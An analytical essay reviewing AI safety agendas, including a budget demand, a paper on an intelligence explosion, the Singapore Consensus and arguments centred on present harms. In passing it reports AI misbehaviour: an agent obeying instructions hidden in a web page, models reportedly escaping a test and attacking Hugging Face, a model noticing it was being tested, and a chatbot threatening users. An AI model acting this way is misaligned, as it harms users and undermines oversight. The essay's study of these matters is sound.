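- Resilience: society needs tools to detect and resist attacks that use AI, such as software that spots a network of fake accounts before an election.

Resilience depends partly on solving the other problems. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" predicts that capable AI systems will eventually get around defences designed by humans, so defenders will also need powerful AI, which must itself be safe. Resilience is therefore a weaker fallback if the work on making systems safe fails. The paper says it is uncertain whether technical work can solve these problems in time, and that extreme governance measures would be needed if it can't.

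### A third of the budget

Bengio and colleagues call on "major tech companies and public funders" to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to these problems and to ensuring safety and ethical use. In the preprint, they had asked for the same share for safety and ethical use, without tying it to the list of problems. Both times they describe the share as comparable to funding for AI capabilities. This is a bit puzzling, because a third is only half of the remaining two-thirds. The comparison holds if much of the rest goes to something other than capabilities, or if "comparable" means only that the two sums are of similar size.

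The statements from the dialogues worded this demand differently. The Oxford statement, as published by CHAI, calls on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to "AI safety", without mentioning ethical use. It also calls on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises the Beijing statement as calling for over a third of research funds to go to safety. People from two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, but the newsletter notes that this doesn't commit either company to any concrete measure.

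Take an imaginary company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research and development. It would owe safety at least $3 billion. If it now spent 3%, or $270 million, it would have to multiply its safety budget by eleven. Whether it really spends 3% depends on what it counts:

| What the company counts as safety | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research on interpretability and oversight | $180 million | 2% |
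| The same, plus security and testing before release | $540 million | 6% |
| The same, plus training models to follow instructions reliably | $3.24 billion | 36% |

If safety research is defined as broadly as possible, the company already meets the demand. There is some reason to include training a model to follow instructions, since an assistant that ignores them is unsafe, but this training also makes the model easier to sell.

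There seems to be no reliable public figure for what real companies spend on safety. The 1–3% estimate is about publications, which are a poor guide to spending because some papers cost far more than others and companies have commercial reasons to keep their capabilities work secret. The true share of spending could be higher or lower. Public funding is easier to trace but much smaller. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Congress give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, which would be less than 3% of what the imaginary company owes.

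Better data on the share of research spending that goes to safety may be coming. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the British research organisation GovAI of a 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, includes the allocation of research spending among the things companies should have to report. But Chan and colleagues want that spending broken down into staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI systems that do research. To learn the share for safety, regulators would also have to ask what the work was for.

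### Objections and replies

Some critics think the argument is too speculative to justify large costs now. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody knows how AI will develop, but reply that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They add that rules tied to capabilities impose little burden if the capabilities never arrive, and that a weak system's safety is easy to demonstrate. This is a good defence of the rules, but it does little to support the demand that companies spend at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, because they would have to spend that money however slowly AI progressed.

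The share looks arbitrary, and "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" doesn't show how it was chosen. A quarter or a half would fit the paper's reasoning about equally well. A fair answer is that the exact number matters little when safety accounts for so small a share of research, and that a round figure is easy to remember and campaign for. A better-founded target would need some estimate of how much useful safety research another billion dollars would buy. There may not be enough trained researchers to spend so large an increase well in the first year or two.

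Unlike the preprint, the published paper provides a partial test of what counts as safety spending, because a regulator could ask which of the nine problems a project addresses. Robustness would still be difficult to judge, since nearly any work that makes a product more reliable could count as robustness work.

Companies complain that regulation stifles innovation. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), a co-author of the paper calls this ridiculous and says there are "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". The comparison doesn't show how much the proposed rules would slow useful research.

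### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) has one sentence on the idea that AI progress speeds up further AI progress. On 28 September 2026, seven of its authors, including Hinton and Bengio, and fifteen others made that idea central to a new argument. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. The group (Chan and colleagues) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think it could happen through better software alone, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years.

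Their model shows when the process would speed up rather than fade. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

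The central values of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, are based on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI. With the average values of λ and β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today.

The result is much less certain than it looks. The 90% ranges for two of the three subfields include values of r below 1, at which progress slows down. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so the estimates may count some gains from hardware as gains from software. The calculation assumes full automation, while Anthropic says its systems complete 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling in about two weeks,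 but a single large training run can now take three months or more. The authors suggest that developers could respond to this bottleneck by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but they concede that nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

Experts disagree about whether any of this is likely. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of AI researchers thought an intelligence explosion at least as likely as not, though the institute campaigns on AI risk and the survey predates most of the evidence. Participants at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed partly about whether AI-assisted research is more than a mundane extension of existing software tools. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, allows for cases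 in which the gains quickly fizzle out. Ord also warns that self-improvement could speed up capabilities relative to safety research, widening the gap that worried the scientists in 2024.

The 2026 authors instead want auditors placed inside companies, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and isolated networks for some automated research. They still want governments to support safety research where companies neglect it, through prizes, tax incentives and grants of computing power, but they no longer ask for a third of the budget or any other fixed share, and they don't explain why. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a company could hire many more safety researchers and still fall behind on safety, because progress would also depend on how much computing power it gave to safety work.

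## The Singapore Consensus and the case for a shared technical agenda

Companies could get more out of their spending on safety research if they shared the results instead of each working on the same problems in private. Much of the Singapore Consensus is based on this idea. Its organisers wanted scientists from rival companies and countries to agree on which safety problems most need work, and to do some of that work together.

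### Why rivals might share

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that Boeing and Airbus compete for the same customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. Neither gains much from the other's crashes, because a crash can put people off flying altogether. The paper adds the examples of nuclear energy and the space shuttle, where famous accidents set back progress for everyone. A serious AI failure in one country could likewise make customers and governments elsewhere wary of all AI products.

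The organisers call the research that rivals could share "areas of mutual interest". They credit the idea to a 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues, including Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum, on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical safety. In the first edition, the phrase meant research and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. By 2026 it meant work on which they could collaborate with "minimal downside risks". This is a weaker claim, since a company that could safely share its test results may still choose not to because preparing them for outsiders takes its engineers' time.

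Rivals could, for example, share records of serious incidents. Suppose a company's AI agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends a customer's files to a stranger. If the company reports this to a shared database, its competitors can check their own agents for the same weakness before a criminal exploits it.

Another example is data filtering, which the London signatories asked for. Casper and Mindermann propose that developers share their filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, because filters are easy to pass on and no developer benefits from having that material in its data.

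That last claim is a bit too simple for biology. The organisers note that some laboratory protocols are useful for both harmless and harmful experiments. A company that filters strictly might therefore sell a worse research assistant than a rival that doesn't filter at all. Developers lose little by sharing the filter, but using it may put them at a disadvantage, so they would probably also need to agree to use it.

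### Where the aircraft comparison breaks down

The comparison works well for accidents. If one manufacturer finds that the bolts on a door work loose, other manufacturers can check theirs, and the news is of little use to an attacker. AI safety knowledge is often more dangerous to publish. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, researchers have to try hard to draw that ability out of it, and a criminal who read their methods could do the same.

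Song and colleagues recognise this problem. They think a company or country might want to warn others if it discovers that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for eliciting the more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. A company can easily announce a finding without revealing its method, but other scientists need to know how the company reached the finding in order to check it.

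Safety research can also help competitors, since a company that publishes a better way to supervise its models may be giving its rivals a better way to train theirs. Aircraft makers presumably face this too. If control software makes a plane both safer and cheaper to fly, its maker has an obvious reason not to share it. Casper and Mindermann warn that developers could use better ways of overseeing highly intelligent systems to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor. They also warn against "safetywashing", their term for work that researchers justify as safety but that provides no net benefit to safety.

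AI failures can also be easier to hide than airliner crashes. A crash is public, and government investigators examine it whether or not the manufacturer wants them to. An AI company can keep a failure in its own laboratory secret, so a voluntary database would miss the failures that companies most want to hide.

The organisers' case is therefore strong for warnings, agreed risk thresholds and common testing standards, but weaker for the methods behind dangerous-capability tests and for oversight research. Casper and Mindermann reasonably limit their claim to work outside "sensitive intellectual property". But they also describe better evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest that may be critical within months, so some of the most urgent work is among the hardest to share.

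### The first edition

The first conference took place on 26 April 2025, and Singapore published the resulting Singapore Consensus on 8 May. The Singapore Consensus covers technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI, and leaves out research on policy. It calls for research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful".

Leaving out policy made agreement easier. American and Chinese scientists can both accept that existing tests can't rule out a harmful capability, even if their governments disagree about who should run the tests and what should happen to a company that fails one. The agenda still touches on politics. One item is research on tracking AI chips, including those distributed illegally. This is a delicate subject between the United States, which has restricted exports of its best chips, and China, which wants them.

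The agenda has three areas, which Song and colleagues present as layers of defence. If one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm.

**Risk assessment** means estimating how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. It includes the controlled virology studies that the London signatories cited, as well as the science of measurement. Researchers have few standard, repeatable ways to measure properties such as deception, and a model's apparent values can change a lot with simple details of the test setup. Better measurements would let regulators compare models fairly and would reduce the need for large safety margins.

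Another problem is how to let outsiders test a model securely. A developer doesn't want testers to be able to copy the model, and testers don't want the developer to learn the exact tests, since it could then train the model to pass them. Song and colleagues describe an ideal in which each side keeps its secret. They consider this technically possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test needs and build efficient systems to provide it.

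**Development** covers deciding what a system should do, building it, and checking that it does so. The first step can go wrong even when the goal is simple. For example, a developer that rewards a chatbot for answers users approve of may end up with one that flatters them.

Song and colleagues suggest that developers could leave out one of three properties when building a system: autonomy, generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither intelligent nor general. People can easily control both. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control, so one line of research is how to remove risky knowledge from a general model, or limit its ability to act alone, without making it useless.

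To check AI systems, some researchers hope to turn part of what a model has learned into ordinary code and prove mathematically that the code is safe. The Singapore Consensus illustrates the limits of this approach with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how she recognises her mother. Much of what makes AI models useful may be similarly hard to write as code. Nobody can yet give strong mathematical guarantees about how a frontier system will behave.

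**Control** means watching a system after developers have built it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Even an off switch needs research, because a system may run on many computers at once, and one that is driving a car has to hand the task to something else before it stops. Another project is to develop the chip mechanisms that the Venice signatories suggested for verification. These would reveal who is running what, and how much.

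The hardest problem in this area is supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors and may resist oversight. People think slowly and lose concentration, which limits what they can supervise even with help from other AI systems. The Singapore Consensus does not claim that existing approaches will work for systems well beyond human ability.

### What the second edition changed

Singapore held the second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026 and published the new edition in July. The biggest change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which means society's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from AI failures and misuse. Casper and Mindermann say it was added because AI misuse and malfunctions had become more frequent, which showed that prevention alone wasn't enough.

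Part of the new area was already in the first edition, under the heading of control. That edition had a good deal on monitoring the wider world of AI, such as tracing where a harmful model came from.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph at the end of the control area | A separate area |
| Monitoring the spread and use of AI | Part of control | Part of societal resilience |
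| Companies' internal use of their own AI | No separate entry | A research priority |
| Science of measurement | A separate entry | Scattered among the entries on testing |
| Containment of risky systems | A separate entry | Mainly research on limiting what agents can affect |
| Agents that deal with other agents | Testing, authentication and cooperation | Also reputation systems, contracts and market rules |

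The change on containment unluckily came in July, the same month that OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test and attacked Hugging Face.

Casper and Mindermann point out that resilience is awkward to research because societies get better at handling disasters through practice, but nobody wants many disasters to practise on. They propose learning as much as possible from the smaller harms of the next few months, especially AI-assisted cyberattacks, before larger ones arrive. They want researchers to develop tools that help defenders more than attackers and to find faster ways to repair software after someone discovers a flaw. This work is needed because new AI models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and either attackers or defenders can benefit from a discovery if they act on it first.

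Misuse is the first of three subjects that the second edition newly emphasizes. Participants in one 2025 competition found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. According to Casper and Mindermann, developers have made safeguards take much more work to defeat. But a determined person can still get through, so research also has to deal with what happens afterwards.

Open-weight models are the second. The best ones trail the leading closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the task. Their users can switch off outside filters and retrain the model, so a safeguard is useful only if it survives retraining. In 2025 Song and colleagues reported that people could often undo the best protections with dozens of small training updates. A year later the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge could withstand several hundred. The figures come from different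 studies, so this is only a rough sign of progress, and several hundred updates is still very few.

Filtering the training data looks more promising. In one experiment, a model trained without certain biological texts was over ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material later as models with safeguards added after training. Researchers don't yet know which other capabilities this works for. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so a company that finds a gap in its filter afterwards can't cheaply start again.

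The third subject is oversight. When the testing company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested. It did this so often that Apollo concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Developers have also begun to use AI systems to check other AI systems, but nobody has verified that the checkers are trustworthy. Casper and Mindermann ask for ways to verify them and for basic figures on how far companies have automated AI research.

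The second edition also has a guide for officials that sorts the research into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control. This is useful because most governments organise their departments by type of danger, while the agenda's four research areas follow the order in which engineers work. An official responsible for biosecurity, for example, can find research on how much models help attackers, thresholds for unacceptable risk, data filters and the screening of DNA orders in one place, although these topics appear in three different research areas of the agenda.

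### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report covers AI agents, whose mistakes are harder to catch than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to intervene between steps. It groups existing practices from companies, governments and academic research under ten principles: least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability, runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. It is more practical than the main report and describes its findings as exploratory.

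Least privilege means that an agent gets only the access it needs for its current task. An agent that books a flight needs your travel dates and permission to make one payment. It doesn't need your whole inbox, and its permission to spend money should end once it has bought the ticket. In ordinary computing, administrators often set permissions once, but agents change tasks constantly, so their permissions have to change too. Under the companion report's division of work, the agent's developer ties permissions to tasks, the business using the agent decides which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud company provides an isolated place for the agent to run.

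Traceable identity means people can tell which agent did something and on whose authority. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent asks a second agent to find a supplier, and the second asks a third, which orders ten thousand umbrellas instead of a hundred. If each agent has its own identifier and the system records each delegation, the shop can find out which agent made the mistake and who is responsible. Without those records, the three operators can blame one another. Such records would matter even more in an incident like July's attack on Hugging Face.

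Interruptibility means that people can pause, stop or reverse what an agent is doing. If an agent starts paying invoices twice, the accounts department should be able to stop that batch of payments without shutting down the whole payment system, and then recover the money. The companion report recommends separate stop mechanisms for a single task, a session and the whole system, all placed outside the agent's control so that the agent can't disable them.

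Least privilege is the best evidence in either edition that rivals can agree on technical matters. Singapore's guidance for developers includes it, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has told organisations to apply it and not to give agents administrator rights. Alibaba, a Chinese company, and the American companies Cisco and Okta have jointly written a framework for authorising agents' actions. But least privilege is an easy case, since security engineers accepted the basic rule long before AI agents existed, and companies want it because customers won't buy agents they can't trust. According to the companion report, the principle isn't yet an enforceable regulation. There is less agreement on groups of agents working together, where much of the basic research remains to be done.

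### The cost of leaving out policy

The organisers say that more research wouldn't have prevented many recent failures. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could probably have avoided some of the past year's incidents with established methods, such as testing models for misuse before release and monitoring them afterwards. Researchers had predicted some of the most prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but market incentives were too weak to make companies act. For sexual deepfakes, the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove, according to the guide for officials. The authors concede that scientific progress may not be "even the main bottleneck".

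This admission is admirably frank, but it weakens the case for the agenda's scope. For example, a company might leave a working safeguard switched off because a competitor's product is faster without one. A safeguard that was cheaper or didn't slow the product down might help a little, but a rule that applied to both companies would help much more. Researchers can study whether such a rule would work, but a funder who followed the Consensus closely would have little reason to pay for the study.

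The second edition already goes beyond its own scope. It includes research on why companies fail to apply safeguards, on better incentives inside organisations, and on market rules and institutions for AI agents, all of which is close to policy research. It leaves out similar questions that researchers could study, such as whether fines or lawsuits do more to change companies' behaviour, who should pay outside auditors, and whether compulsory incident reporting makes companies report more or look less carefully for problems.

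The technical work also depends on policy. Song and colleagues note that researchers can assess how AI companies manage risk only as far as the companies disclose it. Casper and Mindermann therefore end by asking policymakers to help scientists by getting frontier developers to report more.

The organisers could fairly reply that the dialogue statements already call for laws, and that a document with no position on legislation is easier for government employees and company researchers from several countries to sign. There is some merit in using one text to call for rules and another to explain the science. But neither the dialogue statements nor the Consensus contains a detailed agenda for finding out which rules work, and the experience of the past year suggests that this might be some of the most useful research to do.

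### Who has used it

In SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a short introduction to the first edition, the organisers describe that edition as a "living document" that should support discussion among policymakers and scientists and encourage international research. Casper and Mindermann write in the second edition that they hope it will inform research funding. Neither SCAI's introduction nor the 2026 main report names a funder, safety institute or government that changed its plans because of the first edition.

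This doesn't prove that nobody has. Funders don't always announce what influenced them, and the second edition is only a few months old. Staff from several government safety institutes took part in both conferences, so those institutes at least know about the agenda. The companion report cites the first edition on the new risks that agents bring, but there the organisers are citing their own work.

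Any influence the Consensus has had would be hard to detect, because Song and colleagues based the first edition partly on research agendas already published by other organisations, including Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the British institute now funds research on a topic in the Consensus, it may be following its own earlier agenda. A call for grant applications that cited the Consensus would be better evidence, as would an institute adding a topic after one of the conferences and giving the Consensus as its reason.

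## The case for putting present harms and ethics at the centre

Many researchers think these documents should have started with the people AI systems already harm, and they object to how much attention scientists, companies and governments give to catastrophe. Most of the best-known objections are slightly older than the documents, dating from May to October 2023, when critics were responding to the one-sentence statement on extinction and Britain's plans for the Bletchley summit. The critics were therefore objecting to AI safety in general, and their arguments apply to some of the later texts much better than to others.

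### Documented harms and conjectural ones

*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes two cases in which AI harmed people. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles to look for fraud, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. Healthcare software meant to direct care to the neediest patients used past spending as a measure of need, and it discriminated against Black patients because less had historically been spent on them. There is no comparable known case of people permanently losing control of an AI system.

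A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called for an end to talk of a future doomsday "when AI poses risks today", and for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead of "fearmongering narratives". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay published the day after the extinction statement, argues that there is little reason to trust governments with future harms if they won't do the hard work of dealing with present ones. The essay accepts that extreme risks belong in the conversation but says they should not dominate it.

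Records of a harm prove that it is real, but they don't show that it is bigger than a harm that hasn't happened yet. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a hundred million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, which would justify a lot of precaution. The critics can fairly answer that the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess. More records of present harms can't settle this dispute, because it is about how much weight to give to guesses about unprecedented events.

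The evidence has also changed since 2023. After the break-ins of July 2026, "conjectural" is a poor description of AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own, though it still fits a permanent loss of control. The objection is therefore stronger against the Oxford statement, about dangers in the coming decades, than against the London statement, about attacks within a year.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that AI could kill millions without being especially intelligent, for example if someone built a flawed system into nuclear weapons, and that work on present problems such as military misuse would reduce that danger too. This argument is persuasive for weapons but less so for dangers that appear only when a system is more capable than its supervisors.

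### Who decides what counts as safety

On 30 October 2023, the day before CHAI published the first dialogue statement, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter about the Bletchley summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter for the campaign group Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. According to the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*, Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, and Open Rights Group. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". In the passage that UNI Global Union reprints, they also objected to a closed event about the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations" that wanted to shape the rules.

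They objected to how safety was defined as well as to who was invited. Suppose scheduling software in a warehouse wrongly marks a worker as lazy and she loses her job. If safety means preventing catastrophe, this isn't a safety failure, and a government safety institute has no reason to investigate it. That definition leaves her case to some other body, which may have less money or may not exist.

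Some critics don't think a longer list of dangers would solve this. At the time of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that her speech still anchored policy to "safe AI".

Others would keep the word "safety" but use it more broadly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) treats the field as all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and concludes that researchers should judge work on bias, misinformation and privacy on its merits. The White House had already included discrimination under safety in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety*.

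The investor Mike Solana, quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, calls this merging of terms "totally absurd". He compares human extinction with complaints about who appears in AI-generated pictures, which is unfair because the Dutch families would have been harder to dismiss. But he has a point that one word can hide a disagreement. If a minister promised money for "safety", both the dialogue scientists and the letter's signatories could think they had won. A wider definition gives work on present harms a claim to some of the budget but doesn't determine how much.

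The organisers of the later documents have partly responded to the complaint about whose injuries count. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the Singapore Consensus, describes a challenge in which Singapore brought in experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and elsewhere to test advanced models for regional languages and values. Brookings (2025) hosted a project on AI safety and the global majority, with contributors from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Oceania. But including experts from more countries is not the same as including people whom software has fired or accused. A workshop report from Stanford Ethics in Society calls community advocacy groups a "notable omission" from much safety work, but acknowledges that their precise role is still an open question.

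### Causes outside the software

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) appeared in *Science* ten months before "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Seth Lazar is a philosopher and Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office. They noted that big AI companies were supposedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and concluded that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI. Researchers who take this approach study the software together with the people who use it, the organisation that bought it and the rules they all work under.

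In the Dutch case, a more accurate model would have accused fewer innocent families, but it wouldn't have changed how much money officials demanded or how easily a family could challenge them. Other harms occur when the software works perfectly. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Is Already Stirring Debate*, says the spread of AI is pushing down wages. A system that follows its owner's instructions exactly can push wages down at least as much as an unreliable one.

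Lazar and Nelson were writing about AI safety in general, but their argument applies most strongly to the Singapore Consensus, which leaves out policy and whose organisers admit that weak incentives caused some recent failures. It applies much less to the dialogue statements, which consist mostly of demands for laws. Many people who worry about extinction also accept that institutions are part of the problem. Brauner and Chan list competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes of AI harm, and cite Microsoft's rushed release of a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users.

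Defenders of technical work can reply that institutions need tools, since a regulator can't enforce a ban on discriminatory lending software without a way to detect discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report a related complaint from engineers that a call for "justice" doesn't tell them what to change in a model. This is a reasonable criticism of some ethics papers, but many good remedies don't involve changing a model. For example, a right to have a human official reconsider a fraud accusation would help people whatever software the authority used.

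Technical and institutional research are compatible in principle, though they compete for funding. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes areas where researchers could combine them.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract?

If money and attention are limited, whatever goes to preventing extinction can't go to people AI has already hurt. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They cite, among other sources, a *Wired* article in which Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute accuses effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, of pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) has a version of the argument for medical readers, in which misinformation and threats to privacy start to seem trivial compared with the end of humanity.

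Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, reply that the same measures would often help with both kinds of danger. They want public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on AI's social effects. Audits are their best example, since outside auditors have already exposed bias in face recognition and could also check whether a system can copy itself. But these are different tests and may need different experts, so an auditor with a small budget would still have to choose between them.

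*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false. Its main evidence is the largest direct test of the idea, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

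In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

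The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted P-value in brackets is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if this value is below 0.05.

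| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact supports the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. In that study, participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

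This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about what critics such as Gebru fear most. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an official with one bill to draft or one grant to award has to choose between them. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage and lobbying. Lazar and Nelson were worried about decisions like the British government's £100 million investment in a new taskforce on AI models, which ministers made without surveying the public.

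Researchers could test whether interest in extinction has diverted funding from present harms by comparing grants for work on discrimination before and after 2023, or by counting how many of a safety institute's projects deal with present harms. Roytburg and Miller provide limited evidence. They sorted papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, and found 2,959 on ethics, 2,874 on safety and 609 that mixed the two. Ethics research hasn't disappeared, but counts of conference papers are weak evidence about funding, and nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in extinction.

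Both agendas have recently lost ground in American politics. Hendrix (2025), in *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, cites a *Wired* report that a federal agency told partners of the US AI Safety Institute to stop mentioning "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". An official who wants fewer limits on AI has reason to cut both kinds of research. This suggests that the wish to build AI faster may be their biggest rival for attention, though they may still compete with each other when money is available.

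Campaigners who fear extinction may even do better by talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) find that public concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. Some of these researchers come from advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

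### Statements that start from present harms

Critics have also gathered signatures. In 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing published a "Statement on AI Harms and Policy". Nelson and more than 150 academics, researchers and policy specialists signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

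*Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, is the closest counterpart to the documents discussed here. Tech Policy Press' *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* dates the letter to 21 March 2025, about five weeks before the first Singapore conference. The signatories affirm that AI "can exacerbate bias and discrimination in society" and that governments need to adopt guardrails. They cite thousands of studies from the past decade.

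The letter states a consensus about a finding, so it is firmer than most of the dialogue statements, which depend partly on forecasts. Its claim is still modest, because "can exacerbate" leaves open how often AI does so and by how much. The letter has no research agenda to help funders choose projects, and its signatories say only that solutions are a matter of ongoing research, innovation and policy.

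Three signatories were more specific when Hendrix interviewed them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, wants research on how to detect, reveal and adjust a language model's biases, including any against conservatives. He also wants developers to test systems before and after release. Emma Pierson of the University of California, Berkeley, wants products tested across groups, so that speech recognition works for a Texan accent and self-driving cars recognise darker-skinned pedestrians. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University hopes grant reviewers will use the letter when somebody questions whether bias matters.

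Much of this is close to what the dialogue scientists want. They have also asked for tests before release and monitoring afterwards, although they would look for different faults. Bengio and Tegan Maharaj, who are both listed as authors on the first Singapore Consensus, also signed the letter. It would be wrong to treat the two groups as opposing teams, though signing both texts doesn't show which problem a person would fund first.

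### Joining the two agendas

A growing number of researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and addressing long-term risks. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend separating judgments about particular risks from the politics of risk. This is sensible, because a person can think that companies exploit talk of extinction and still think the danger is real. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* covers human control of AI alongside individual liberty, families and communities. In a session described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Stuart Russell introduced an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name includes both aims. Roytburg and Miller welcome the association but note that its call for papers still tended to separate the topics.

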